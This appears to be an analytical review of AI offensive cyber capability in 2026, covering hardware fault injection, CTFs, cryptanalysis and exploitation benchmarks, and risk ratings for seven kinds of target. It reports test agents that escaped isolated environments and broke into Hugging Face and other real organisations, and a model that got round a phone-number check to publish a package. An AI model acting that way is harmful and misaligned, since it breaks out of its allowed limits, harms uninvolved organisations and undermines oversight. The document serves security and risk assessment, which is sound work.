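One false claim in the judging task is that wiping a key from memory straight after use is enough to stop a "cold boot" attack, in which someone reads the memory chips after cutting the power. A good explanation has to include the fact that memory keeps its contents for a while without power, and that cooling the chips extends this time.

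Models gave the right verdict on 88.5% of the claims, but their explanations for those correct verdicts earned only 53.4% of the available marks. A model that always answered "false" would have been right 62.7% of the time, so a correct verdict alone is weak evidence of understanding. Another language model marked the explanations, though its marks agreed fairly well with a human checker's.

Fault injection had the lowest average of the six subjects on multiple choice (84.8%) and on judging claims (41.1%), but the highest on code. Only eight claims and five coding tasks were about fault injection, so these results can't establish a firm ranking.

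The results on diagnosis are more relevant to bench work. The five strongest models earned 87% of the marks for explaining how something works, but 75% for identifying the likely cause of a problem and a way to check it. Bench work constantly requires diagnosis, because a bad connection, a wrong setting and a well-protected chip can all produce no results. In earlier side-channel tests, agents often blamed noise for their own mistakes, which would waste a lot of time on a slow device.

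Zhou and colleagues tested no Claude or GPT-6 models, so the strongest models of autumn 2026 may do better. Their questions also describe every problem in words, whereas someone working at a real bench has to notice what is relevant without such a summary.

### Disturbing a chip at the bench

In voltage fault injection, the attacker briefly changes a chip's supply voltage while the chip performs an important step, such as checking a password. The attacker has to choose the size, timing and duration of the change. If the change is too small, it has no effect, and if it is too large, the chip crashes. The useful combinations are rare and differ between devices, so finding one can take thousands of attempts.

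Hossain, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) automated this search in *GlitchLab*. Their system is a commercial platform from the test-equipment company Keysight. It chooses a combination, applies it to a real chip, sorts the response into one of five classes and uses the result to choose the next one. It also restarts the chip after a crash.

The five classes matter because a failed attempt can show how to adjust the next one. If the chip runs normally, the disturbance may have been too weak, and if the chip crashes, the disturbance may have been too strong. The software can therefore halve the range of durations it is searching after each informative attempt. If the useful durations are 1/64 of the range, six halvings will find them, whereas random attempts would take about 64 on average. The right timing is harder to find because the chip runs normally whether the disturbance comes too early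 or too late.

The platform has two new search methods, neither of which uses a language model. One divides the possible combinations into regions and keeps a running average of how useful each region has been. The other predicts how the chip will respond using random forests, which combine many simple decision trees. Researchers published several automated searches of this kind for voltage attacks in 2013, before today's AI agents existed.

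The researchers tested the platform on three boards of the same model, running an encryption program, a password check and a simple loop. Both methods produced the desired fault in every test. The faults made the chip accept a wrong password, leave the loop early, or produce faulty encrypted output of a kind that can reveal the key.

On the encryption program and the loop, the new methods needed between 2 and 85 times fewer attempts than established search methods. On the password check, the established methods failed within 5,000 attempts. But the comparison is unfair to the established methods, which had to search a much wider range of timings. The researchers had already narrowed the range for the new methods by studying the program or measuring the chip's activity. The results therefore show that the whole set-up is efficient, but not how much of the gain comes from the search methods.

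The two new methods used the same narrowed range but suit different purposes. The one based on random forests repeated a successful fault 7 to 21 times more often, which would help an attacker who needs a reliable result. The other would help a manufacturer that wants to block every combination that disturbs the encryption program, because it found 30% more of them.

People still had to do everything that came before the search. Hossain and colleagues assume that someone has already found a way to disturb the chip's power supply. Someone also has to connect the instruments, set the target program to run repeatedly, and define what counts as a successful fault in it. The reported savings in attempts and time don't include this skilled preparation.

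A language model could in principle choose the combinations, since the platform lets different search methods control the same instruments. Its help would be limited because running each attempt takes much longer than choosing it. A better model could reduce the number of attempts but couldn't make the chip restart faster. Running several copies of an agent would help only if the attacker had a bench for each one.

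Language models may be more useful for the preparation, such as finding the right connection on a circuit board from a photograph or working out why an instrument shows nothing. These tasks would be a harder test than written questions. None of these four studies had a language model operate instruments on a real device, so they don't show how well one would do.

### Getting to the device

Contests give some evidence about how AI handles challenges that require a physical object. According to Macaulay and colleagues, the three challenges at the Insomni'hack contest that resisted the top team's use of AI did so for different reasons.

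The organisers had to hand over one eight-gigabyte file physically because the AI tools couldn't take it in. This is more a limit of the harness than of AI. Once a person has copied the file to a computer, an agent can search it with ordinary programs without reading it all at once.

Another challenge was the game on a physical console. An agent could give advice, but a person would have to tell it what was on the screen and press the buttons. A camera and an electronic controller might replace the person, but few teams have time to build that connection during a contest.

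In the third, called Socializer, an agent could suggest how to persuade the organisers, but a player still had to do it in person.

This account is only a few lines long and covers one team. It omits whether the players solved these three challenges without AI and whether another team found a way to use AI on them. It illustrates three obstacles but doesn't measure how well they work.

Ph0wn is a French contest with many physical devices. Its lead organiser, Axelle Apvrille, and a colleague concluded from it that "hardware is not immune to AI" (Apvrille and Cauquil (2026), in *Chain of Thought F\*\*\*s everybody*). The March 2026 edition had around 200 participants, too many to share the devices easily, so the organisers often gave out simulators or copies of the firmware with the secrets removed. Teams used AI to develop attacks on these, then adapted the attacks to the real devices. One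 team used AI to find an unintended flaw in a challenge called Pico Bank, and solved the challenge without understanding it.

The same could happen outside a contest. An attacker who can get a copy of a device's firmware, or buy an identical device, can let an agent do most of the work in private. The attacker then needs access to the victim's device only for the last step, perhaps for only a few minutes.

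Requiring physical interaction also gave less protection than the organisers had hoped. In *CTFs and AI*, Apvrille warns that this defence fails when the device has a serial, USB or network connection. A person can then plug in a cable and let an agent do the rest. Challenges on old Minitel terminals with no network link worked well. A device therefore resists AI mainly when a person has to perform every action and relay every observation.

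Even these results may overstate the protection. Fewer than 30% of the players who answered Ph0wn's survey had a paid AI account, so some challenges may have resisted AI because the players had weak AI tools. For every challenge, some teams said that AI had helped and others said that it hadn't.

Other organisers have turned to in-person events. A finalist's blog post, *TISC @ DEF CON Singapore 2026 finals* (2026), describes an on-site final in April in which 50 players had six hours to solve five challenges. The organisers told the finalist that they had worked hard to stop language models, especially Claude Opus and Mythos, from solving the challenges easily, and holding the event in person gave them more ways to do so. This shows only what the designers expected to be difficult for AI.

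### People as hands

If an AI system can't reach a device, a person might connect it instead. In the simplest arrangement, used in these contests, a willing partner connects the cable and the agent does the technical work, so the partner needs less skill. Someone who has never read firmware could still buy a smart lock, open it and follow instructions.

It is uncertain how well a beginner would follow such instructions. RAND's trial measured how much AI helps people, but all its tasks involved software. Mistakes are more serious in hardware work, because a slip with a probe can destroy the device and a beginner may not notice a detail that the AI needs in order to give good advice. A trial that gave beginners the same device, the same tools and different amounts of AI help would be much better evidence.

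A hired stranger is less useful than a partner. A courier could collect a parcel or plug in a small device without knowing why, but might also ask questions, refuse, make mistakes or later identify whoever paid. Each extra site also needs another visit, so the cost rises more with the number of targets than it does for attacks over the internet.

An attacker who uses deception doesn't need a knowing accomplice. Someone claiming to be from the maintenance company might persuade a receptionist, by phone or email, to connect a cable. Socializer is the only one of these contest challenges that comes close to testing this, but it is a poor guide because it required a face-to-face meeting, which rules out an AI system. The organisers also knew that players would try to persuade them and wanted the challenge to be solvable, whereas a real receptionist may be unprepared but has no reason to let the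 attacker succeed.

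## Why AI is stronger at some attacks than others

An AI agent that finds a missing permission check in a chip's firmware may not notice that an electricity company's customers can refer themselves for its £20 credit. Researchers have proposed several reasons for contrasts like this, and the reason for a weakness affects how easily it could be overcome. A few good write-ups could be enough if models are weak at an attack because little has been published about it, but they won't help if the attack requires an instrument the model doesn't have.

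### Five explanations

The most familiar explanation is that AI does best at attacks that people have often described in public, because models learn from those descriptions. If this is right, AI should be good at injection and at famous attacks on ciphers and processors, but poor at finding unknown weaknesses.

One reason is that language models work with text, so they should do best when the whole problem is text, such as source code or a web request. They should do worse with compiled programs, noisy measurements and circuit boards.

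Agents also work by trial and error, so they may do best when they can quickly tell whether an attempt has worked. Crashing a program would then be easy for them. Business-logic errors and side channels would be hard to exploit, because a failed attempt on a vulnerable target can look much like an attempt on a secure one.

Access to tools could matter more than any of these factors. An agent needs a browser to test a script injected into a web page, and lab equipment to induce faults in a chip. If tools are the main limit, AI should be about equally good at every attack that needs only an ordinary computer.

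Finally, models may be unable to produce new ideas. If so, they would fail when an attack needs a method that nobody has published. This would limit them much more in cryptanalysis than elsewhere, because most attacks on websites, programs and devices reuse known methods.

The table compares the level of skill that each explanation predicts with the level that tests have found.

| Kind of attack | Write-ups | Text | Quick checks | Tools | New ideas | Skill in tests |
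|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web: injection and cross-site scripting | High | High | High | High | High | High |
| Web: business-logic errors | Medium | High | Low | High | High | Low |
| Memory corruption: crashing a program | High | High | High | High | High | High |
| Memory corruption: taking control | High | Medium | Medium | High | High | Medium |
| Cryptography: known attacks | High | High | High | High | High | High |
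| Cryptography: new weaknesses | Low | High | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Side channels measured by software | High | Medium | Low | High | High | Medium |
| Hardware: reading firmware and designs | Medium | High | Medium | High | High | Medium |
| Hardware: bench work | Medium | Low | Low | Low | High | Little evidence |

The quick-checks explanation fits best, with one mismatch in the eight rows that have results. But the ratings are rough, and anyone who fills in such a table already knows the results, so a good fit is weak evidence. The large mismatches are more informative. Three explanations predict that AI will be good at business-logic errors, because exploiting one takes only a browser and a familiar trick, but agents did poorly at them in tests of 2025 models and in contests up to early 2026.

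Experiments that change one factor at a time are better evidence, and researchers have run a few.

### What published knowledge adds

Models memorise some answers. *Reveree* tested for this by giving models the descriptions of reverse engineering challenges, without the programs, and asking for the flags. Claude Opus 4.7 reproduced 7.4% of the picoCTF flags exactly, but no model reproduced a complete flag from the NYU collection. Memorised flags inflate some scores, but they can't explain success against targets that have no published answer.

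Fluri and colleagues also tested whether agents succeed when given the knowledge they lack. They repeated their tests on 49 breakable schemes with a published account of each attack in the agent's folder. Opus 4.8 broke 45 schemes, up from 36, Sonnet 5 broke 40, up from 37, and Mythos 5 broke 44, up from 42. The agent never opened the document in nearly half of the successful cases, so some of the gain may be luck.

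When the document did help, it usually directed the agent to an easier goal. On the Round2 scheme, Sonnet 5 had used up its time on a lattice problem with 801 dimensions. The document pointed it to a shortcut that used public parts of the encrypted message.

The models also differed in how much they seemed to remember. Claude models often named the known attack, while GPT-5.5 rarely did. To break the old cipher FEAL-4, GPT-5.5 turned the code into equations and used a general-purpose solver to find the key. GPT-5.5 still broke one more scheme than Opus 4.8, the best model at reconstructing published attacks. A model can use what it has read without naming it, so GPT-5.5 may still have relied on recall, but recognising the attack was not the only way to succeed.

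Models do well at browser exploitation, which seems to support the explanation that they are stronger at attacks with more published write-ups. People find it extremely difficult, but Macaulay and colleagues argue that this difficulty helps the models because it attracts the research they learn from.

All four models in the ExploitGym study exploited a smaller share of kernel flaws than of browser flaws, even though people have published a great deal about exploiting the Linux kernel. An agent can run a script in a browser component and see the result at once, whereas a kernel crash leaves little information. Good documentation and quick feedback probably both help with browsers.

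### Programs without source code

Macaulay and colleagues say that cryptography was the first category AI mastered because its challenges are easy to express in language and code. By the same reasoning, compiled programs should be much harder for AI to attack.

*CyberBinGym* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 100 real memory flaws from 53 open-source projects. Each agent received two compiled versions of a program, one with the flaw and one without, but no source code or description of the flaw. The agent had to produce an input that crashed only the flawed version, and to take control of a running copy and retrieve a secret flag.

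| Agent | Right crash (of 100) | Took control (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 in Codex | 88 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 85 | 6 |
| Kimi K3 in Kimi Code | 64 | 0 |

The older GPT-5.5 scored 82% on CyberGym, which draws on the same collection of flaws but gives agents a description of each one. The tasks and models differ too much to measure how much working without source code lowers an agent's score, but the best agents can now find and trigger most flaws without it.

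GPT-5.6 didn't do worse on more complex programs either. It took control in 15% of the 20 tasks that the researchers rated least complex and 27.5% of the 40 they rated most complex. Wijayadi and colleagues suggest that larger programs may offer more to exploit, but with so few tasks, the difference could be chance.

*HackWorld* (2025) reports that reading the screen was no longer the main obstacle for agents that attack websites by using a computer much as a person does. The agents noticed useful clues but failed to combine them into a plan. AI's reliance on text now seems to explain its weakness mainly where nobody has converted the situation into data, as with the game on a physical console at the Insomni'hack contest.

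### Quick checks and suitable tools

An agent can see that a program has crashed, but not whether the corrupted memory will let it take control of the program. At least one agent took control in 22 of the *CyberBinGym* tasks, so control was possible in those 22. Opus 5 got no further than a crash in 13 of them, and Kimi K3 in 17.

One of the flaws was in Apache Arrow, a data-processing library, and all three agents used it to cause a crash. Opus 5 concluded that the flaw only let it read memory. GPT-5.6 kept changing its input until the program overwrote memory too, and then took control of the program.

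Wijayadi and colleagues also tested GPT-5.6 on 20 tasks with and without the repaired version of the program. With it, the agent produced the right crash in 18 tasks and took control in 5, compared with 11 and 2 without it. The agent can use the repaired version to check that an input affects only the flawed program, but comparing the two versions also shows where the flaw is. The experiment doesn't show how much each of these helped.

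The results also vary between runs. Given three attempts at each of 20 tasks, GPT-5.6 produced the right crash in 68% of attempts, and at least once in 90% of tasks. Comparing one run with the repaired version to one run without it therefore gives only a rough estimate of the repaired version's effect.

Evidence from other fields supports the idea that AI is stronger at attacks whose results can be checked quickly. Agents studying processors made fewer mistakes when an automatic check or hardware measurements could expose their errors, and XBOW used a browser check to discard false claims of cross-site scripting.

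Agents seem to need the right tools to succeed at all. In one study, agents without a browser solved none of the cross-site scripting challenges. But the right tools don't guarantee success. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026) analyses 200 failed attempts and separates failures caused by problems such as missing tools from those caused by poor planning, such as committing too early to one line of attack. On a practice network where an attack needed 5 to 10 steps across several machines, 79% of failures persisted even with better tools.

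The agents in *CyberBinGym* all worked in the same environment but used it differently. In 15 of GPT-5.6's 20 successful attacks, it ran a program that finds existing code an exploit can reuse. Kimi K3 tried such a program in only one task.

Agents in published tests still lack the basic requirements for hardware bench work. They would need someone to connect the instruments, and even then the feedback would be slow and ambiguous.

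### Lattices and new mathematics

In July 2026 Macaulay and colleagues wrote that language models still consistently failed at advanced lattice problems and at problems involving complex isogenies, which are maps between the curves used in some forms of cryptography. In their view, models recombine patterns from their training data and can't produce new mathematical logic, so when a problem has no precedent, they make up false results or repeat the same steps without making progress.

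An earlier study, *AICrypto* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), also found that models struggled with lattice problems, though they did well on familiar weaknesses. It tested 17 models on 150 cryptography challenges from CTFs. The best model solved 56%, while human experts averaged 81% on a subset of 100. A lack of basic knowledge doesn't explain the gap, because the best model scored 98% on multiple-choice questions, above the best human expert's 94%.

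In the same month as the Warwick paper, Anthropic published Mythos Preview's attack on HAWK, a signature scheme that relies on a lattice problem and had survived two years of expert review. Mythos 5 also broke SIKE, an isogeny scheme, in Fluri and colleagues' tests, but it used an attack that was already public, so the result shows only that a model could carry out difficult isogeny mathematics, not invent it.

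The attack on HAWK shows that AI can solve at least some advanced lattice problems. But it took days of work, a large budget and a restricted-access model, so it doesn't contradict the observation that AI struggles with these problems in contests, where teams have less time and use commercially available models.

The attack on HAWK is less clear evidence against the explanation. Matthew Green writes on Cryptography Engineering that the attack only combined known tools. If so, it is compatible with the view that models only recombine what they have learned. But that view then gives little basis for predicting what models can't do, because cryptographers had studied HAWK for years without realising that known tools could roughly halve its bits of security. Other unsolved problems may also need only a better combination of known tools, and nobody can say in advance which ones.

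The explanation may also be impossible to refute, because people can describe almost any discovery afterwards as a combination of older ideas. For a fair test, researchers have to define what counts as new before they start.

The experiment with the AIMer signature scheme came closest to testing whether models can invent attack methods, because the models had probably never seen the attack. Fluri and colleagues found that none of them reproduced its central method, even when that method was the most efficient one available. Several models started in the right direction but relied on general-purpose software that stalled. This is some evidence that models struggle to invent methods, although two found a shortcut of their own.

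### When the model doesn't try

Sixth, models may sometimes fail because they give up. Anthropic reports that Claude at first wouldn't try to improve attacks on versions of AES with fewer rounds. Claude wrote that five and six rounds were "just genuinely hard" and that there was nothing easy to find in the most-studied cipher of its kind.

The researcher replied that models tend to treat the task as impossible and need a lot of prompting. Claude then rewrote its harness to search for new ideas and found some that helped against six rounds. The researcher suggested trying seven rounds.

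Over roughly the next day, the researcher sent three short messages. One told Claude to look for new attacks instead of simple ones. Another rejected Claude's proposal to switch to a different cipher, and the last asked for proper research rather than "low hanging fruit". None contained any mathematics, but Claude then found the main idea for its improved attack.

*Frontier Lag* (2026) discusses the "elicitation gap", the difference between what a model does in a particular test and what it could do with better instructions, better tools or a better harness. It cites a 2024 METR finding that, on some agent tasks, these improvements mattered much more than the model version.

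*CyberBinGym* includes a more controlled example. With reasoning set to maximum, GPT-5.6 produced the right crash in 18 of 20 tasks and took control in 5. With reasoning switched off, it produced the right crash in 6 and never took control. The average cost per task was about $31 with maximum reasoning and $2 with none, so a tester who switched reasoning off to save money could have concluded that the model had no skill at exploitation.

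The AES episode wasn't a controlled experiment, because nobody ran the same search without the encouragement, and the harness and the target also changed along the way. Encouragement also can't make a secure cipher weak, and a model is often right to call a scheme secure.

The episode suggests that AI may look worse than it is at some attacks because the model has read that they are difficult. Similarly, Fluri and colleagues report that in the AIMer tests, Opus 4.7 recalled textbook estimates of how much work an attack would take and abandoned an approach that Opus 4.8 used successfully.

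### Checking as the bottleneck

Green argues on Cryptography Engineering that checking results is now the bottleneck in AI cryptanalysis. Models can make real discoveries, but he finds them even better at producing misleading results that look real.

Claude took about a week to develop the idea for the AES attack, but Anthropic's researchers spent several hundred hours learning enough cryptography to check it and preparing the paper. The researchers weren't cryptographers, so specialists might have been faster.

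Green makes an exception for attacks that people can run. Anyone can run the code for the HAWK attack and see whether it recovers the key to the small version. The AES attack would take far too long to run, so people have to check the written argument that it works. Researchers can write some proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. But the computer checks only whether the proof establishes the statement the researchers wrote. If that statement left out the time needed to search the attacker's enormous table, for example, a valid proof could still exaggerate the attack's speed. An expert has to check that the statement means what people think it means.

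The argument applies less outside theoretical research. A thief with a copied car key doesn't need a proof, because trying the key shows whether it works. Defenders have more to check, since they must decide which of many plausible reports describe real flaws. Even in cryptography, the attacks that are hardest to check are often too slow to use. Green himself expects human checking to slow progress mainly on results that fall short of a devastating attack.

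The bottleneck also limits what researchers know about AI's abilities. CryptanalysisBench can't score slow, theoretical attacks, so some of AI's apparent weakness at finding them may come from a lack of measurement.

### Which gaps should close first

If quick feedback matters most, AI should improve first where an attacker can practise on a private copy and check each step automatically. Taking control of a program meets both conditions. ExploitBench already scores the steps between a crash and full control, and developers could use similar checks to train or guide agents.

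AI should improve next at side-channel attacks that rely on software measurements, because an attacker can plant a known secret on their own machine and check whether the attack recovers it. For the same reason, AI should improve faster at attacking new or little-studied cryptographic schemes than at attacking AES, as long as the attacks are quick enough to run.

Business-logic errors should take longer, because no general check can determine what the owner of a particular service intended. Bench work should also take longer, because feedback is slow. Full-strength symmetric ciphers are different, because there may be no practical attack to find.

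If agents learn to find business-logic errors reliably while still failing to exploit most memory flaws, quick feedback can't be the main explanation. Researchers could also test this explanation directly by giving the same model the same tasks with and without an automatic check.

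## Which targets the uneven skills put at risk

An electricity company may encrypt its customers' records with AES and still have them stolen because an employee chose a weak password. AI's poor record against full-strength ciphers doesn't protect that company, because an attacker who guesses the password doesn't need to break the cipher. Working out which targets are at risk therefore means looking at whole attack paths.

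### Does one weakness protect anything?

The argument that AI's weaknesses give little protection rests on three premises: an attacker needs only one complete path into a system; AI is already good at some kinds of step, such as finding common web flaws, adapting published exploits and using stolen passwords; and most valuable systems have at least one path made up entirely of such steps. The conclusion is that an agent that can't break a cipher or open a smart lock will get in some other way.

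Hardly anyone disputes that an attacker needs only one path, and test results support the claim about AI's skills. It is doubtful, though, that most valuable systems have an easy path. A company with hundreds of employees, old software and nobody watching the network at night may have one, but the owners of the best-protected systems have spent years closing easy paths. For example, a bank might keep its most important keys in a special chip, so that every path to them includes at least one very difficult step. An AI that can't do that step can't reach the keys, whatever its other skills.

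Both arguments can be right about different systems. An attacker has other options besides the difficult step when targeting the ordinary company, but can't avoid it when targeting the bank.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent has three ways into a company. It has a 60% chance of getting in through a web flaw, a 30% chance with a leaked password, and a 1% chance by extracting a key from a device. These numbers are invented. If the three outcomes are independent, the agent fails only when all three attempts fail, so its chance of getting in is

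$$1 - (0.4 \times 0.7 \times 0.99) \approx 72\%$$

The company can lower this chance by closing some of the paths.

| Paths the company closes | Agent's chance of getting in |
|---|---|
| None | 72% |
| The device | 72% |
| The leaked password | 60% |
| The web flaw | 31% |
| The web flaw and the leaked password | 1% |

Now suppose that another company is set up so that the attacker has to complete all three steps, one after another. The agent's chance falls to

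$$0.6 \times 0.3 \times 0.01 = 0.18\%$$

If AI gets better at attacking devices and the 1% rises to 30%, the agent's chance of success rises only from 72% to 80% at the first company, but thirtyfold, to 5.4%, at the second.

Even a 0.18% chance of success is a worry if the attacker doesn't care which company it breaks into. Against 1,000 companies like the second one, the agent has about an 83% chance of breaking into at least one.

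All these figures rest on the assumption that the three steps are independent, which is unrealistic. A company that forgets to update its website probably neglects its passwords too. Suppose half of all companies are careless, and the agent's chances of success at the three steps are 90%, 60% and 2% against them. Against the other half, which are careful, its chances are 30%, 0% and 0%. The averages are the same as before, but where any one step is enough, the agent now gets in 63% of the time instead of 72%. Where it needs all three, its chance is 0.54%, three times the earlier figure. In this example, assuming independence overstates the agent's chance of getting in when any one step is enough and understates it when all three are needed.

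One attempt can also affect whether the next one succeeds. A clumsy attack on the website may alert the staff, who then reset everyone's password, while a successful one may reveal passwords that work elsewhere.

### What agents broke into in 2026

Some of the best evidence about real systems comes from accidents. In July 2026, OpenAI was running hacking tests, including ExploitGym, in an environment that was supposed to be isolated from the internet. It had switched off some of the models' safeguards to measure their full ability. The agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for material that would help them with the tests.

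OpenAI's technical report describes an attack that combined several kinds of flaw. The agents reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in the internal service that supplied them with software packages. They then found Hugging Face users' credentials already exposed online. Errors in how Hugging Face's servers processed uploaded datasets let them read secrets and run commands. Finally, overly broad permissions in Hugging Face's cloud systems let them spread from one server to others.

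The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. In less than 13 hours, they went from controlling part of one server to having administrator access across several groups of machines.

In OpenAI's account, the agents never had to break a cipher, measure a side channel or touch a device. Digital signatures protected some administrator credentials, but the agents stole the signing key and used it to make their own credentials. In an earlier break-in, in June, a coding error let a service accept a credential with an invalid signature, so the strength of the signature algorithm made no difference.

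The breach is good evidence that a path into a large technology company can consist only of steps AI is good at. But the attack was unusual. OpenAI had trained the main model to be highly persistent and never intended to release it, and many agents shared their findings on an improvised message board. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published their own 91-page analysis. OpenAI had asked them to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July.

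The agents also didn't stay hidden. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found evidence that its agents were responsible.

Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found that Claude had broken into three real organisations across six of them. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Claude had been told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Claude used weak passwords, services that required no login, credentials on an exposed page, SQL injection and a malicious software package. It didn't find or need any complex flaws. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July hadn't noticed the break-ins.

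The agents' task was to attack simulated targets, so six runs out of 141,006 isn't a success rate. The incidents also don't show that most valuable systems are this weak. In one of them, the agent scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one. This shows how an attacker who will accept any victim can find a weak one, but it gives little information about the rest.

In another run, Mythos 5 needed an email address to publish its software package. Getting one seemed to require a phone number, which it couldn't obtain, so it looked for an email provider that didn't ask for one. The package ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company that the model hadn't set out to attack.

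### How attackers use AI

Deliberate attackers use AI for a wider range of work. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched each account's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods.

| Activity | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Developing tools, mostly malware | 69% |
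| Disguising malicious code | 65% |
| Collecting files from a compromised machine | 56% |
| Disabling security software or other defences | 55% |
| Moving between machines inside a network | 6.5% |

Most of this work falls outside the five kinds of attack because it happens before or after attackers exploit a flaw. An attacker with a stolen password may need AI only for this work, so AI's scores on web flaws or cryptography may not matter.

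Few accounts used AI to move around inside a network, and attacks on cloud services were relatively uncommon. This could mean that AI was poor at these steps, that attackers preferred to do them themselves, or that few attackers got that far. The sample is also incomplete, because it includes only accounts that Anthropic caught and that Guru and colleagues found detailed enough to analyse.

One group in the data, GTG-1002, shows that AI could already do this work in 2025. The spying operation, which Anthropic disclosed that November, broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. Its agent, running in Claude Code, exploited a server-side request forgery flaw in a public web server, collected keys from the internal network and used them to move through the victim's cloud systems. People set the overall direction and handled the final download of the stolen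 data.

GTG-1002 used 30 of the methods in the catalogue, about as many as dozens of accounts that Anthropic rated medium risk. It stood out because its harness let the agent carry out successive steps without waiting for instructions, so skill at individual steps was only part of what made the group dangerous.

The share of accounts Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Better detection may explain some of the increase. Claude also graded part of the score, so the exact percentages matter less than the direction.

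### Networks with nobody watching

Sperisen and colleagues conclude from the agents' success on all of RAND's challenges that unskilled people will very soon be able to exploit many systems that lack the latest security updates, if they can't already. Beginners used to have to wait for a more skilled programmer to publish an attack program, but an agent can now write one on request.

They also draw a practical lesson from the model that used another model's leftover progress: if a company cleans up only part of a break-in, the next agent may have far fewer steps left.

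RAND's targets and AISI's simulated networks were all passive. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* gives results for two of the AISI networks. On one of them, a simulated company network called The Last Ones, Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10.

A success rate of 60% over 32 steps requires great reliability at each one. If every step were equally hard and independent of the rest, the average chance of success per step would have to be

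$$0.6^{1/32} \approx 98.4\%$$

An agent can reach that level partly by retrying steps that fail. AISI notes that attackers in the ranges start inside the network and aren't penalized for setting off alerts. On a real network, repeated attempts might alert the security team.

Cooling Tower, the other range, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both failed it at first. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, both got stuck on the ordinary computer systems that come before the industrial equipment. In later testing, Mythos Preview completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the 95% interval for its true success rate runs from 11% to 60%.

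These results go out of date quickly. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded that trend.

AI models' skill at evasion seems to have stayed about the same. Irregular's private tasks include an evasion category, and its published results for three OpenAI models cover February to September 2026.

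| Model | Network attacks | Finding and exploiting flaws | Evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 72% | 53% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94% | 85% | 51% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 100% | 52% |

The figures for the last two models come from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. That test had only 22 tasks across all three categories, and Irregular may have changed some of them since February. A model may also do badly at evasion because it isn't trying to hide. Even so, the lack of progress in evasion is striking beside the gains in the other columns. Evasion may decide whether an attack succeeds against a company that does watch its network.

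In Rodriguez and colleagues' framework, this would be a bottleneck, a stage that attackers find very difficult and where defenders therefore have a good chance of stopping them. In 2025 they warned that tests were neglecting evasion in favour of exploitation. Making an already easy stage easier may change little, while a small improvement in evasion could make many attacks feasible at once.

### What OpenAI's Critical level claims

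OpenAI's safety rules use "Critical" for the most dangerous level of hacking ability. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says a model reaches this level if it can find unknown flaws and build working exploits for them "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". A model also reaches it if it can devise and carry out a new strategy against hardened targets, from beginning to end, when told only the goal. A hardened system is one whose owner has added or switched on extra protections and removed unnecessary ways in.

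On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level, and on 1 September it concluded that Astra had. If that conclusion is right, it weakens the argument that well-protected systems are safe because they leave attackers only difficult paths.

The main public evidence comes from two experiments in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the target's source code, web access, standard research tools and up to 64 helper agents. They supervised it for safety but offered no ideas.

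The first target was a widely used browser. After 29 hours, Astra had an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox, but the experts found that this copy lacked some of the usual protections. Astra adapted the attack to the official version in another 12 hours. On the second target, a hardened operating system, Astra started as an ordinary user and gained full control within 12 hours. It used previously unknown flaws in both attacks.

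Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench is weaker evidence. In one task, Astra couldn't exploit the flaw it had been given, so it used a different, published flaw that it recalled.

Irregular tested Astra on FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges on current software and devices with no planted flaws.

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
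| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite (7 challenges) | 0% | 0% |

Astra solved 86 challenges in total, and Sol solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, which seems to conflict with OpenAI's experiments.

The two companies may mean different things by "hardened", and neither names the targets. Astra had no public internet access in Irregular's tests, and it may have had less time. The failure on the hardest challenges doesn't prove much either, because a model that solves a third of such challenges on average would still sometimes fail all seven.

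OpenAI's evidence shows that Astra can break into at least some hardened software without help. OpenAI describes only two such successes, so whether Astra meets the "many" in the definition of Critical depends largely on the company's judgement. OpenAI has a commercial interest in its model seeming powerful, but calling it Critical also obliged the company to delay parts of its work and add safeguards. Both targets were software that Astra could read and attack repeatedly in private. The experiments didn't test a system that an attacker can't copy, or one protected by a separate chip or by having no network connection.

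### Seven kinds of target

The table uses this evidence to rate seven kinds of target. The ratings are rough judgements and assume that attackers use the strongest models of late 2026 without their makers' safeguards.

| Target | Skill that usually decides the outcome | Danger from AI | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public web services | Finding common web flaws and exposed credentials | High | High |
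| Company networks | Linking many ordinary steps while staying unnoticed | High if nobody is watching; otherwise unclear | High for unwatched networks, low for others |
| Phones and browsers | Exploiting memory corruption through several layers of protection | Medium | Medium |
| Cloud hosts | Misusing credentials and permissions, or escaping from a virtual machine | High for a single customer's systems; low for the barriers between customers | Medium |
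| Hardware key stores | Finding firmware flaws, or attacking the chip itself | Low for copying a key; higher for misusing it | Low |
| Industrial control systems | Getting through the office network, then understanding the equipment | Medium | Low |
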